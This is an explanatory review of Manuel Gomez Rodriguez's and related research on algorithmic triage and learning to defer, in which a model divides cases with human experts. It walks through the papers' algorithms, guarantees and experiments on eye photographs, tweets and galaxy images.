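# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's research on algorithmic triage between humans and machines

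## Why divide cases between people and a model?

In algorithmic triage, a machine learning model decides some cases and passes the rest to human experts. A hospital might let a model read most of its eye photographs and have specialists read the rest, and a newspaper might divide reader comments the same way. Triage is part of a wider field called learning to defer, which studies models that can hand cases to someone else. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which either the model or a person decides each case, with a second line of research, in which a person makes every decision and researchers study what support to offer.

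Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, began publishing on triage with co-authors in 2019. The next year he won a grant of 1.49 million euros from the European Research Council, as Saarland Informatics Campus reported in *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant*. It funded Human-Centric Machine Learning, a project that ran from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2025 according to the grant record, GSI's *Human-Centric Machine Learning* (2021). The project's premise was that human and algorithmic decisions influence each other, while most models are trained as if they would act alone. *A more human approach to machine learning*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, says the project aimed to develop models that allow for this feedback, work at different levels of automation (the aim that covers triage),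 anticipate how people will adapt their behaviour to get a favourable decision, and give people insights they can act on.

### A good average can hide bad cases

High blood sugar can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade each photograph from 1 (no disease) to 5 (most severe). A patient with a grade of 3 or more needs a specialist.

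Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a neural network on more than 1.6 million such photographs and compared it with doctors on 1,958 others. To establish the correct grades, three retina specialists graded every photograph separately and then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. The network matched the consensus grades about as well as an individual ophthalmologist did. Even the three specialists, when working alone, had each missed between 18% and 26% of the photographs that showed moderate or worse disease.

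The network and the doctors also made different kinds of errors. The network was off by two or more grades on 56 photographs, and it rated the disease too severe on 53 of them. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists was that far off on 36 photographs, and it rated the disease too mild on 22 of them. Krause and colleagues attribute the network's tendency to overrate severity to their own tuning, which was meant to miss as little disease as possible. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez give an example of a case that is hard for a machine in their slides for *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. It is a retinal photograph with yellow spots that suggest drusen, a different eye condition, but are caused by diabetic retinopathy.

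De, Okati and colleagues (2019) start from this unevenness in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, the first of the triage papers. Experts are so scarce, they observe, that patients wait months for a diagnosis and publishers close comment sections their staff cannot keep up with. Giving every case to a model would clear the backlog, but on some cases models make far more errors than their average suggests, and more than the experts would.

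### Losses, policies and levels

To train a model for the retinal task, a clinic needs photographs labeled with the correct grades. For triage, it also needs the grades that ordinary doctors gave the same photographs, or some other estimate of how often doctors misgrade them.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a decision is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Another squares the difference between the grade given and the correct grade, so grading a 5 as a 3 gives a loss of 4. The loss is called the model loss when the model decides and the human loss when a person does. Since doctors disagree, the human loss on a photograph is an average over the doctors who might see it. If one doctor in four would miss the disease, the human loss is 0.25 using the 0-or-1 measure.

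Ordinary training adjusts the model to minimize its total loss over all the training photographs. This assumes full automation, in which the model decides every case.

A triage policy is the rule that says, for each photograph, whether the model or a doctor decides. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write it as π(x), which equals 0 if the model decides photograph x and 1 if the clinic defers it to a doctor. The triage level, b, is the largest share of photographs that may go to doctors. Write m(x) for the model's answer, h for the doctor's, y for the correct one and ℓ for the loss. The clinic then looks for the policy and the model that together minimise

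L(π, m) = E[(1 − π(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) · ℓ(h, y)], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ b,

where E is an average over photographs, correct answers and doctors. Only one of the two terms survives for any given photograph, because π(x) is either 0 or 1. Setting b to 0 gives full automation. At b = 0.2 the doctors may see up to a fifth of the photographs, though the policy is free to send them fewer.

The number of cases deferred to people is limited because human decisions cost money. De, Okati and colleagues (2020) reason in *Classification Under Human Assistance* that people must be paid for each prediction they make. The early papers therefore cap the number of deferred cases, while the later one caps the share.

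### Abstaining at a fixed cost

Models that can decline to answer are much older than this formula. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri credit Chow with the first study of the trade-off between errors and refusals, and they set out the standard version of the problem. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, a fixed amount c for a refusal, and 0 for a right label. The best rule is therefore to refuse whenever the chance of being wrong is at least c. With c = 0.2, the figure used in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model labels a retinal photograph as diseased only if it estimates a more than 80% chance of disease. With c = 0 it would refuse everything, and from c = 0.5 upwards refusing never lowers the expected penalty, because a coin toss is right half the time.

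The calculation leaves out the doctor who takes over after a refusal. It assigns every refusal the same penalty, whether any doctor could read the photograph or most could not. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that using a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person who takes over has the same loss on every case.

People are more accurate on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Its uncertainty alone would be a reason to pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the model should decide them. So they replaced the fixed penalty for passing on a case with the loss incurred by the actual decision-maker, and called this learning to defer. They tested it on simulated decision-makers because records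 of real human decisions were hard to get.

Some later triage papers undersell the work of Madras and colleagues. Okati and colleagues cite it as part of a literature that they describe as having no human expert to take over the deferred cases, classifiers that "just pay a constant cost", and training that covers every label, as under full automation. That is a fair account of much of the literature, but Madras and colleagues include a human loss in their training objective and count the model's errors only on the cases it keeps. The loss that Cortes and colleagues use also ignores wrong labels on refused cases. The newer elements in the work of Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors are the hard cap on how many cases people take and the proofs about how well an algorithm can do under it.

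### Deferring after ordinary training

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) included real doctors in their study, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They argued that discussions of automation had confused how well an algorithm predicts with which cases it should be given, and they used the retinal task to separate the two.

They trained their diagnostic network in the ordinary way on doctors' grades, using every training photograph. It produced a probability for each of the five grades. They added the probabilities for grades 3 to 5 to get the chance that the patient needed a specialist, and set the cut-off so that the network referred as many patients as the doctors did. Without changing this network, they trained two small ones, one to predict where doctors would err and one to predict where the diagnostic network would. They subtracted the predicted model error from the predicted human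 error to get what they call a triage score, then gave the photographs with the highest scores to the diagnostic network and the rest to the doctors.

Measured against adjudicated grades, the doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the network had an error rate of about 4% when it decided every case. The best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors were more accurate than the network on only about 5% of the photographs, so anyone comparing only the average error rates would have favored full automation.

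Part of that improvement comes from doctors giving more opinions on each remaining case, rather than from matching cases to whoever is better at them. Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' grades constant, so each photograph the network took over freed a grade for another. If the network decides half of the photographs, each remaining one gets two opinions instead of one. The formula that Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors minimise leaves out this benefit, because it keeps the human loss on a photograph the same however few photographs the doctors see. The drop from 4% to 3.5% is therefore evidence for dividing the work, but a poor guide to how much their methods would gain.

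The network made no errors on the first 44% of photographs in the ranking, so even a clinic that considers a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's would have a reason to automate those. It is less clear how safe this would be for new patients. On a second set of photographs, with noisier grades, one of three training runs placed two of the network's mistakes early in the ranking, and the error-free share dropped from 24% to 10%.

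Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the true errors, which no clinic could know in advance, and the gains were much larger than with predicted errors. The weak point was therefore predicting who would err. Their predictor of human error had learned to recognise photographs on which doctors disagree, but doctors can agree and still be wrong. In Krause and colleagues' data, even the majority vote of three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease.

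### Training for the cases the model keeps

Raghu and colleagues trained their diagnostic network on all the photographs, including the kind that doctors would later handle. When a model cannot fit every case well, training it this way can reduce its accuracy on the cases it still decides, in order to improve predictions on the deferred cases that will never be used.

In an invented example, a clinic has four eye photographs to grade. Two show healthy eyes, with a correct grade of 1, and two show severe disease, with a correct grade of 5. The loss is the squared difference between the given grade and the correct one. The model can only give every photograph the same grade. Doctors can take two of the four, and they grade severe disease perfectly but are one grade off on healthy eyes. A model trained to grade all four photographs gives each a 3, for a loss of 4 per photograph and 16 in total.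 If the clinic keeps this model and defers the two severe photographs to doctors, the total loss falls to 8, because the model still grades the healthy eyes as 3. If the clinic instead retrains the model on the two healthy photographs, it grades both as 1 and the total loss is 0.

Okati and colleagues show the same progression in their slides, on a toy problem with a single input. The error is 0.53 under full automation, 0.20 when triage is added only after training, and 0.09 when the model trains on the cases it will keep. The problem is only an illustration, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what would happen on real data.

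If the doctors are ever away, a specialised model can do worse than one trained for full automation. In the four-photograph example, the retrained model on its own would label both severe eyes healthy, for a total loss of 32, twice that of the fully automated model.

The harder problem is that the clinic does not know the right division beforehand. In their regression paper, De and colleagues explain that each way of dividing the cases has its own best model, but the division must be optimised too. To decide whether a person or the model should assess a photograph, the clinic needs to know the model's loss on it, but that loss depends on which photographs the division gave the model for training.

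Alternating between refitting the model and redividing the cases until nothing changes does not guarantee the best answer. Suppose the clinic in the example starts by sending the two healthy eyes to the doctors. The best model for the other two eyes answers 5 and makes no errors, so the total loss is 2, from the doctors' small errors. The clinic has no reason to change the division, since this model would lose 16 on each healthy eye and a doctor loses only 1. Changing only the model or only the division therefore does not help, but changing both together could reduce the total loss to 0. The clinic cannot try every division either. With 100 photographs, 20 of them for the doctors, there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose the 20, and the clinic would have to fit a separate model for each.

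## The first algorithms: regression and classification, 2019–2021

De and colleagues began with a kind of model that is easy to fit once someone has decided which cases it will handle. In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, first presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020, the model predicts a number, such as a severity score, as a weighted sum of a case's features. They adapted ridge regression, a standard method that chooses the weights w by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖w‖². The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit the noise in its training data.

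Let S be the set of training cases that go to people, and c(x, y) the average squared error a person makes on a case. The task is to find the S and w that together minimise

The regression algorithm chooses a set S of at most n cases for humans to handle and fits a linear model with weights w for the rest. It minimizes Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ) over cases i in S + Σ [(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²] over cases j not in S, subject to |S| ≤ n, where c(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the human error on case i and λ sets the strength of regularization.

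The case that a model fits worst is not always the best one to defer. In a small invented example, the cases are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 9), the model is a line through the origin with no ridge penalty, and a person, whose error is 0.5 on any point, can take one of them. A line fitted to all three points has a slope of 2.29 and misses (2, 2) by the most. Deferring that point leaves a total loss of about 6.74, or 4.10 after refitting the line to the other two. If the person takes (3, 9) instead, a line with a slope of 1 fits the other two points exactly, and the total loss is 0.5.

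Finding the best S is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every data set, and none can unless a large class of difficult problems can be solved quickly too. De and colleagues prove this with a special case in which people make no errors, there is no penalty, and the correct answers lie on a line except for at most n corrupted ones. Finding the best S then means fitting a line while ignoring an unknown set of bad points, a problem that earlier researchers had shown to be NP-hard.

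### Deferring one case at a time

The greedy algorithm starts with the model deciding every case. For each case, it computes what the total loss would be if a person took that case and the model were refitted to the rest. It defers the case that gives the lowest total, then repeats until people have n cases. On the three points above, the totals are 11.58 for deferring (1, 1), 4.10 for (2, 2) and 0.5 for (3, 9), so it correctly defers (3, 9). With 320 training cases and 96 deferrals, it needs about 26,000 refits, which is feasible for a model this simple.

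The algorithm can still go wrong because it never takes back a case it has deferred to humans. Suppose five eye photographs have correct grades of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4, the model must give them all the same grade, and doctors, who make no errors, can take two. The algorithm first defers the photograph graded 1, which is the best single deferral. The lowest total loss it can then reach with its second deferral is 2.67, whereas deferring both photographs graded 4 would have given 0.67.

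The greedy answer's worst-case shortfall depends on whether the benefit of deferring cases is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Under submodularity, adding a case to a larger deferred set helps no more than adding it to a smaller one. Triage can break this rule. In the earlier example of two healthy eyes graded 1 and two diseased eyes graded 5, deferring one diseased eye lowers the squared error from 16 to 10.67, and deferring the other lowers it to 0, so the second deferral helps twice as much as the first.

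De and colleagues therefore use a looser condition. Deferring a case early must help at least 1 − α times as much as deferring it later, where α = 0 means full submodularity. Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez had shown in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications* (2018) that, for such functions, greedy selection achieves at least 1/(1 + 1/(1 − α)) of the best possible value.

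The guarantee that De and colleagues derive from this result cannot hold as printed. They apply the share to the negative logarithm of the loss, which is below zero because they assume that the loss is above 1. A fraction of a negative number is closer to zero, so the greedy algorithm would have to do better than the best possible loss. If the best possible loss were 100 and α were 0, for example, the algorithm would have to reach a loss of 10 or less. The guarantee does make sense as a share of the best possible fall in log loss, starting from full automation. Suppose the loss is 1,600 under full automation and 100 under the best division, a sixteenfold fall. With α = 0, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least half of that fall on the logarithmic scale, which means a fourfold fall, to 400 or less. With α = 0.5, the share is a third and the loss is at most about 635. The guaranteed share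 approaches zero as α approaches 1.

The proof also requires a fairly large ridge penalty and, on each case, a human error below a fixed fraction of the squared correct answer. A case with a correct answer of 0 cannot meet the second condition, and some of the eye photographs in the experiments have a score of 0. When the conditions hold, every deferral lowers the training objective, so the algorithm always defers the full n cases. It can do this even when the person is less accurate than the model, because the objective adds the penalty once for every case the model keeps.

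The greedy algorithm divides only the training cases. For a new patient the clinic has no correct grade, so it cannot compute either loss. De and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict, from a case's features alone, whether the greedy algorithm would have deferred it. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network, and copying the decision for the most similar training case. If new cases resemble the training cases, the share that goes to people stays about the same, but the greedy algorithm's guarantee does not cover the second model's mistakes.

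### Tweets and eye photographs

De and colleagues tested the method on about 25,000 tweets that three to five people had each scored for hate speech, and on three sets of about 400 eye photographs that a single expert had scored for bleeding, drusen or swelling. The bleeding and drusen sets contain the same photographs. The baselines included an adaptation of Raghu and colleagues' method, which fits the model to all cases before dividing them between the model and people, and a robust regression method that sends apparent outliers to people.

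The greedy algorithm had lower error on held-out cases than the baselines at most triage levels, and it deferred to people the cases on which the model would have erred most. The error stopped falling once people handled about 30% of the cases. De and colleagues conclude that halving the doctors' workload would leave performance about the same as having doctors decide every case.

In another test on the eye photographs, the researchers made the human error very low on some photographs and high on the rest. As people were given more photographs, the total error fell while there were still some they could score well, then rose once they had to take the others. When the conditions of the proof hold, the algorithm always gives people the maximum number of photographs allowed, n, so a clinic would have to try different values of n to find the one with the lowest error.

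### Support vector machines

Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a patient needs a specialist. In *Classification Under Human Assistance* (AAAI 2021), De and colleagues handle such decisions with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. The machine gives each case a score, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), is zero only if the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. De and colleagues apply the same loss to people's answers so that human and machine errors can be compared.

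They split the objective into a benefit, g(S), and the human loss on the cases in S, c(S). The benefit is how much the machine's loss falls when people take those cases and the machine is refitted to the rest. The benefit is again not quite submodular, and this time they measure the gap with a ratio, γ. The benefits of deferring cases separately must add up to at least γ times the benefit of deferring them together. For the two diseased eyes above, using squared error, the separate benefits are 5.33 each and the joint benefit is 16, a ratio of two thirds.

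De and colleagues use a "distorted" greedy algorithm that other researchers designed for problems of this form. At each step, it multiplies the benefit of deferring each case by a weight, subtracts the full human loss, and defers the case with the highest result if that result is positive. The weight rises with each step and reaches 1 at the last. With ten steps and γ = 1, it starts at 0.39, so the algorithm favours cases that people handle well in the early steps. Unlike the regression algorithm, it can defer fewer than n cases, as it did in simulations with error-prone people. A faster variant examines only a random sample of cases at each step.

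The algorithm returns a set S that satisfies g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · g(OPT) − c(OPT), where OPT is the best possible set. Suppose the best set would cut the machine's loss by 100 at a human loss of 20, for a net gain of 80. With γ = 1, the algorithm guarantees a net gain of at least 43. With γ = 0.1, the bound is negative, so deferring nothing would also satisfy it.

Most support vector machines have an offset, a constant that shifts the whole boundary. For these machines, the minimum that De and colleagues prove for γ shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases. This is because removing a few cases can move the offset a long way and change the loss on every remaining case, so deferring several cases together could help far more than deferring each alone. For linear machines with an offset and training sets as large as those in the experiments on real photographs,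 the minimum would be below 0.001 even with the most favourable data. The guarantee then covers less than a thousandth of the best possible benefit, minus the full human cost, so the case for the algorithm on those photographs rests on its measured performance. For machines without an offset, the minimum does not depend on the amount of data.

### Results with simulated doctors

The experiments used 400, 373 and 705 eye photographs from three public collections, with 60% of each for training. Doctors working alone had error rates of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.20, which were lower than the machine's on the first two collections and higher on the third. De and colleagues let doctors take up to a fifth of the cases, and the combination did better than either alone on all three collections. It also did better than two methods based on the work of Raghu and colleagues at most of the triage levels tested.

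De and colleagues simulated the doctors in these experiments. Each photograph came with one expert's grade, which they treated as correct, and they generated the other doctors' answers at random around it. The error rates of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.20 are therefore settings that they varied deliberately. The chance of an error depended only on the grade, so a blurred photograph was no harder than a sharp one with the same grade. In the 400-photograph collection, a simulated doctor would confuse mild with severe about 2% of the time for photographs with the highest grade and about 38% of the time for those with the second-lowest. The regression experiments used similar simulations, so the levelling-off at 30% also depends on how accurate De and colleagues made the doctors.

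This leaves half of the idea almost untested. The experiments show that the algorithms can find cases that are hard for the model, but with real doctors they would also have to learn which cases are hard for people. The second model in the classification experiments could hardly learn this, because its only input was a photograph's position relative to the machine's decision boundary, which measures the machine's own confidence.

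The tweets are better evidence because the human scores are real. But the correct answer for each tweet is the average of its human scores, including the one being tested, which makes people look more accurate than they are.

### Do people's errors stay fixed?

Both algorithms treat the human error on every training case as a known, fixed property of that case. De and colleagues acknowledge that ability varies between people, and that errors may be linked when one person reviews many items in a session. They suggest that later algorithms could adapt to each person over time.

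People's accuracy also changes over a working day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The researchers built a system whose deferral rule depends on the time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right, and compared it with an ordinary one that ignores time.

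On a task of sorting small photographs into ten categories, the researchers simulated experts whose accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. Accounting for changes in the experts' accuracy over time raised the combined system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, 91.5% to 93.7% and 93.9% to 94.8% for the three annotators. Replaying 200 actual answers from each annotator produced similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to confirm an improvement. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points.

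Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist tiring over a working week. The system's average score for ranking diseased chest X-rays above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. They had exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the real gain is probably smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points on tweets from the collection De and colleagues used for regression, with three invented patterns of drift.

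A harder problem for the early algorithms is that deferral itself can change how well people do. Adding up the human errors, as De and colleagues do, requires that a person's expected error on one case not depend on which other cases are deferred. They justify the sum by saying that people's answers are independent, but expected errors add up even when the errors are correlated.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this. They first showed that deferral can give people an unbalanced set of cases. On chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images, three existing methods, set to defer about a tenth of all cases, deferred between 38% and 48% of that class. They then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third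 saw 90% non-smooth ones.

Participants were right 75% of the time with the even split, and 65% and 66% with the lopsided ones. The analysis found no overall effect of the split (p = .735), but a strong effect on accuracy for whichever class was in the majority (p < .001 for the interaction). Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% with the even split and 62% when nine in ten images were smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run, the more often a change of answer was a mistake. That explanation is exploratory, and the participants were not experts.

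If doctors react in the same way, c(S) is no longer a sum of fixed errors, so the guarantee for the distorted greedy algorithm doesn't apply. The simulated doctors were much more accurate on severe disease than on mild, which made the algorithm likely to assign them mostly severe cases. But the simulation could not have revealed the problem, because their accuracy stayed the same however uneven the mix of cases became.

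## Triage for neural networks, 2021 and after

The greedy algorithms refit the model once for every deferral they consider, which is impractical for a neural network that takes hours to train. Okati and colleagues presented a method at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 that trains the model and divides the cases in the same process. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which lowers the model's loss through many small changes to its weights.

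### The threshold rule

The method minimises L(π, m), the average loss defined in the first section, with at most a share b of the cases going to people. Suppose first that the model is already fixed. Deferring a case replaces the model's loss on it with the human loss and changes nothing else, so the best policy is to defer the cases where this saves the most:

π(x) = 1 if E[ℓ(m(x), y)] − E[ℓ(h, y)] > t, and 0 otherwise.

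The first term is the expected model loss on case x and the second is the expected human loss. The threshold t depends on b and is never negative, so people get only cases on which their expected loss is lower than the model's.

Suppose the gap between the two losses is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 on five eye photographs. With b = 1, the threshold is 0, and doctors take the first three. With b = 0.2, they can take only one, so the threshold must be at least 0.3, and the model keeps two photographs that doctors would grade better. The threshold is the reduction in loss that a deferral must exceed to justify using one of the doctors' limited places.

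The human loss in this rule has to be the average of the individual doctors' losses, not the loss of their average answer, which can be much lower. If the correct grade is 3, and half of the doctors answer 1 and half answer 5, their average answer is exactly right, but each doctor is two grades off and has a squared loss of 4. Okati and colleagues prove that, for squared error, using the average answer understates the human loss wherever experts disagree. A clinic that made this mistake could send doctors photographs that the model would grade better.

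### When a fully automated model is the wrong one

The slope of the loss on each case determines the direction and strength of that case's effect on the model's weights during training. Training for full automation stops when the effects of all the cases cancel out. In the earlier example of two healthy eyes graded 1 and two diseased eyes graded 5, the fully automated model predicts 3, where the slopes of +4 on each healthy eye and −4 on each diseased eye sum to zero. If doctors take the diseased eyes, the remaining slopes sum to +8, and retraining lowers the model's prediction to 1.

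Okati and colleagues prove the general version. It starts with the best model for full automation and uses the threshold rule to choose which of that model's cases to defer. If the average slope over the deferred cases is not zero, some other model does better at the same triage level. If it is zero, the result does not show whether a better model exists.

A model flexible enough to do as well as possible on every case would have an average slope of zero on each, so specialising would not improve it. The result therefore matters most for models that are too simple for their task.

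### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with a model that handles every case, then trains it on small batches. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the model loss minus the human loss on every case and ranks the cases by this gap.
2. It keeps the share 1 − b with the lowest gaps, plus any other cases on which the model beats the person.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on the cases it kept, and ignores the rest.

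As training continues, the model improves on the cases it keeps and often gets worse on the others, which makes the division sharper. The ranking adds little to the training time.

As in the earlier papers, a second model learns to divide new cases between humans and the machine. In the experiments, it was a neural network of the same design as the first.

Okati and colleagues prove that the loss falls with each round of retraining and redividing if the steps are small enough. Their proof uses the exact slope over all cases, but in practice the slope is estimated from a batch, so the loss can rise. The algorithm can also stop at a division that is far from the best, as it does with the five photographs that misled the greedy algorithm. Their grades are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4, the model gives every photograph the same answer, and the doctors are perfect but can take only two. The fully automated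 model answers 2.6, so its largest errors are on the photograph graded 1 and the two graded 4. The algorithm defers the 1 and one of the 4s, and refitting to the other three moves the answer only to 2.67. This leaves the ranking of the errors unchanged, so the algorithm stops with a total loss of 2.67, when 0.67 was possible.

For convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, the paper also gives what it calls a global convergence guarantee. The final average loss exceeds the best possible by at most 4H²Λmax / (Λmin²(1 − b)²), where H is the steepest slope of the loss and Λmin and Λmax are its lowest and highest curvature. This bound does not shrink with longer training, and it is 100 times larger at b = 0.9 than at b = 0.

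The guarantee is empty because its limit would hold even for an untrained model. If a loss curves by at least Λmin everywhere and its slope never exceeds H, the range of weights can be no wider than 2H/Λmin. Within that range, any model paired with its own best policy has a loss at most 2H²/Λmin above the lowest possible, which is at most half the theorem's limit. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, so the case for the algorithm depends on experiments.

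### Four combinations of model and policy

The first experiment used 72 artificial data points. The correct value followed a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of the input and a steep one on the other two, while the model could fit only a single S-curve. The simulated experts were more accurate on the steep stretches.

The model trained for full automation fit a compromise between the two curves and had an average loss of 0.0053. Adding the best triage policy for that model lowered the loss to 0.0020, and training the model for triage lowered it further to 0.0009. Three quarters of the improvement came from dividing the cases and the rest from retraining the model.

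Okati and colleagues then combined the retrained model with the policy meant for the fully automated model. The loss rose to 0.0031, higher than if they had never retrained the model. The retrained model is accurate only on the cases its own policy leaves to it. It is badly wrong on the others, and the mismatched policy left it some of those. A clinic that changed its policy could have the same problem until it retrained the model.

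### Tweets and galaxies

The tests on real data used 24,783 tweets from the collection in De and colleagues' regression experiments, which people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 10,000 images of galaxies, which at least 30 people had each labeled as spiral or "early type", a smoother shape. Okati and colleagues compared their method with four others:

- Score-based triage trains the model on everything and defers the cases on which it is least confident. The paper credits this to Raghu and colleagues, but their own method also predicted human error, so the baseline is weaker than the original.
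- Confidence-based triage trains the model for triage, but assumes that people are equally accurate on every case.
- Full automation triage trains the model on every case and then fits a triage policy to it.
- Surrogate-based triage is a rival method that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

Differentiable triage reached the lowest error rate on both data sets across all methods and triage levels, at b = 0.8 on the tweets and b = 0.6 on the galaxies. Those levels allow people to take most of the cases, so the best results are stronger evidence of improved accuracy than of saved labor.

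As in De and colleagues' tests on tweets, the "correct" label came from the same people who handled the deferred cases, this time by majority vote, so the results are little guide to human error. When those people all agree, they are right by definition. On a galaxy image, a person picked at random from the voters is right at least half the time. The experiments therefore cannot include the cases that Raghu and colleagues' predictor missed, in which doctors agree and are wrong. With b = 1, the policy sent nearly every tweet to people. Okati and colleagues take this as a sign that people were more accurate than the model on all kinds of tweets, but their choice of labels would push the result in that direction anyway. They end the paper by calling for experiments in a real application.

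### One loss for both decisions

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the policy as a single network. They add "defer" to the list of labels, and the system defers a case when that label gets the highest score. The error rate changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, so they use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, describe this loss as the sum of two terms. The first is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The second is −log p(defer), which applies only if the person was right.

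The surrogate is consistent, meaning that of all possible functions, the one that minimizes this loss also has the lowest error rate. That function defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the most probable label. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the threshold rule with t = 0, apart from ties, so the two methods have the same optimal division of cases when there is no cap. The surrogate method can apply a cap after training by ranking the cases, whereas differentiable triage trains a new model for each value of b.

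The consistency guarantee does not cover a network that cannot represent every function, and the surrogate makes it hard for such a network to specialise. When the person is right, the first part still penalises the network for not predicting the label itself, so the loss is lowest when the network splits its probability equally between the correct label and "defer". In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) replaced the two parts with −2 log(p(y) + p(defer)) for cases the person gets right, which lets the network predict the label or defer without penalty.

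Mozannar and colleagues tested the new loss on artificial data that a linear model and a linear policy could divide without error. It reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the older surrogate and 87.0% for differentiable triage. The method of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2% in the same results, although Mozannar and colleagues write that all the earlier approaches fail on this data.

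They also proved that no fast algorithm can be sure of finding a good linear model and triage policy, even when a perfect pair exists, unless a large class of hard problems has fast randomised solutions. If a doctor calls every patient healthy, for example, avoiding errors means sending every diseased patient to the model, which must call each one diseased. Those patients must therefore be on the right side of both the policy's boundary and the model's. Earlier researchers had shown that finding two such boundaries is hard, even for an algorithm that only has to do slightly better than guessing. The new proof complements De and colleagues' hardness proof for regression, and it means that some risk of dividing patients poorly between doctor and model is inherent in the problem.

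In theory, the new loss finds a perfect pair if one exists and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether the loss is also consistent. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) searched for losses with both properties. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the earlier surrogates for choosing among several experts were not guaranteed to find a perfect solution even with a single expert.

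Verma and Nalisnick found a different fault in the original surrogate. Its estimate of the chance that the expert is right is p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)), which is above 1 whenever p(defer) is above one half. This happened on 39.4% of the test images in a simulation. They replaced the shared probabilities with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. The average gap between the expert's predicted and actual accuracy fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points.

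### How differentiable triage did in later tests

Differentiable triage did less well in later comparisons than in its own paper. Verma and Nalisnick closely followed the original setup on the tweets and on 10,000 galaxy images, and their loss function outperformed differentiable triage on both.

Mozannar and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tasks, and differentiable triage was less accurate than the 2020 surrogate on 11 of them. The difference on the tweets was small, at 90.6% against 91.3%. They caution that they tested differentiable triage outside its intended setting, with one human answer per case instead of probabilities. A single answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from reliable knowledge, and differentiable triage uses that answer to rank the training cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) reused their code for the method, so it may have put differentiable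 triage at the same disadvantage.

Differentiable triage fares worse against Raghu and colleagues' approach, which divides the cases only after ordinary training. That approach was more accurate on 10 of the 12 tasks and tied on another. Specialising the model clearly helped only on a task with ten kinds of images, where a simulated expert was perfect on five kinds and guessed on the rest. Differentiable triage was 74.9% accurate there, compared with 62.1% for the simpler approach. A specialised model should help most in such a case, where the network is small and the expert's strengths are sharply uneven.

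One likely reason for the poor results elsewhere is that a model trained only on the cases it keeps has less data to learn from. Mozannar and colleagues found it useful to add back some of the ordinary loss on all cases, so that the deferred ones still contribute to training. They recommend trying Raghu and colleagues' approach first.

Collecting human answers for training is expensive. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to choose which cases to show people, so that a system needs fewer human answers to learn when to defer to a person.

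### Experts with a queue

A fixed b limits the average share of cases that people handle, but does not account for when those cases arrive. If a hospital's difficult scans all come in on a Monday, the specialists fall behind even though the weekly share is within the limit.

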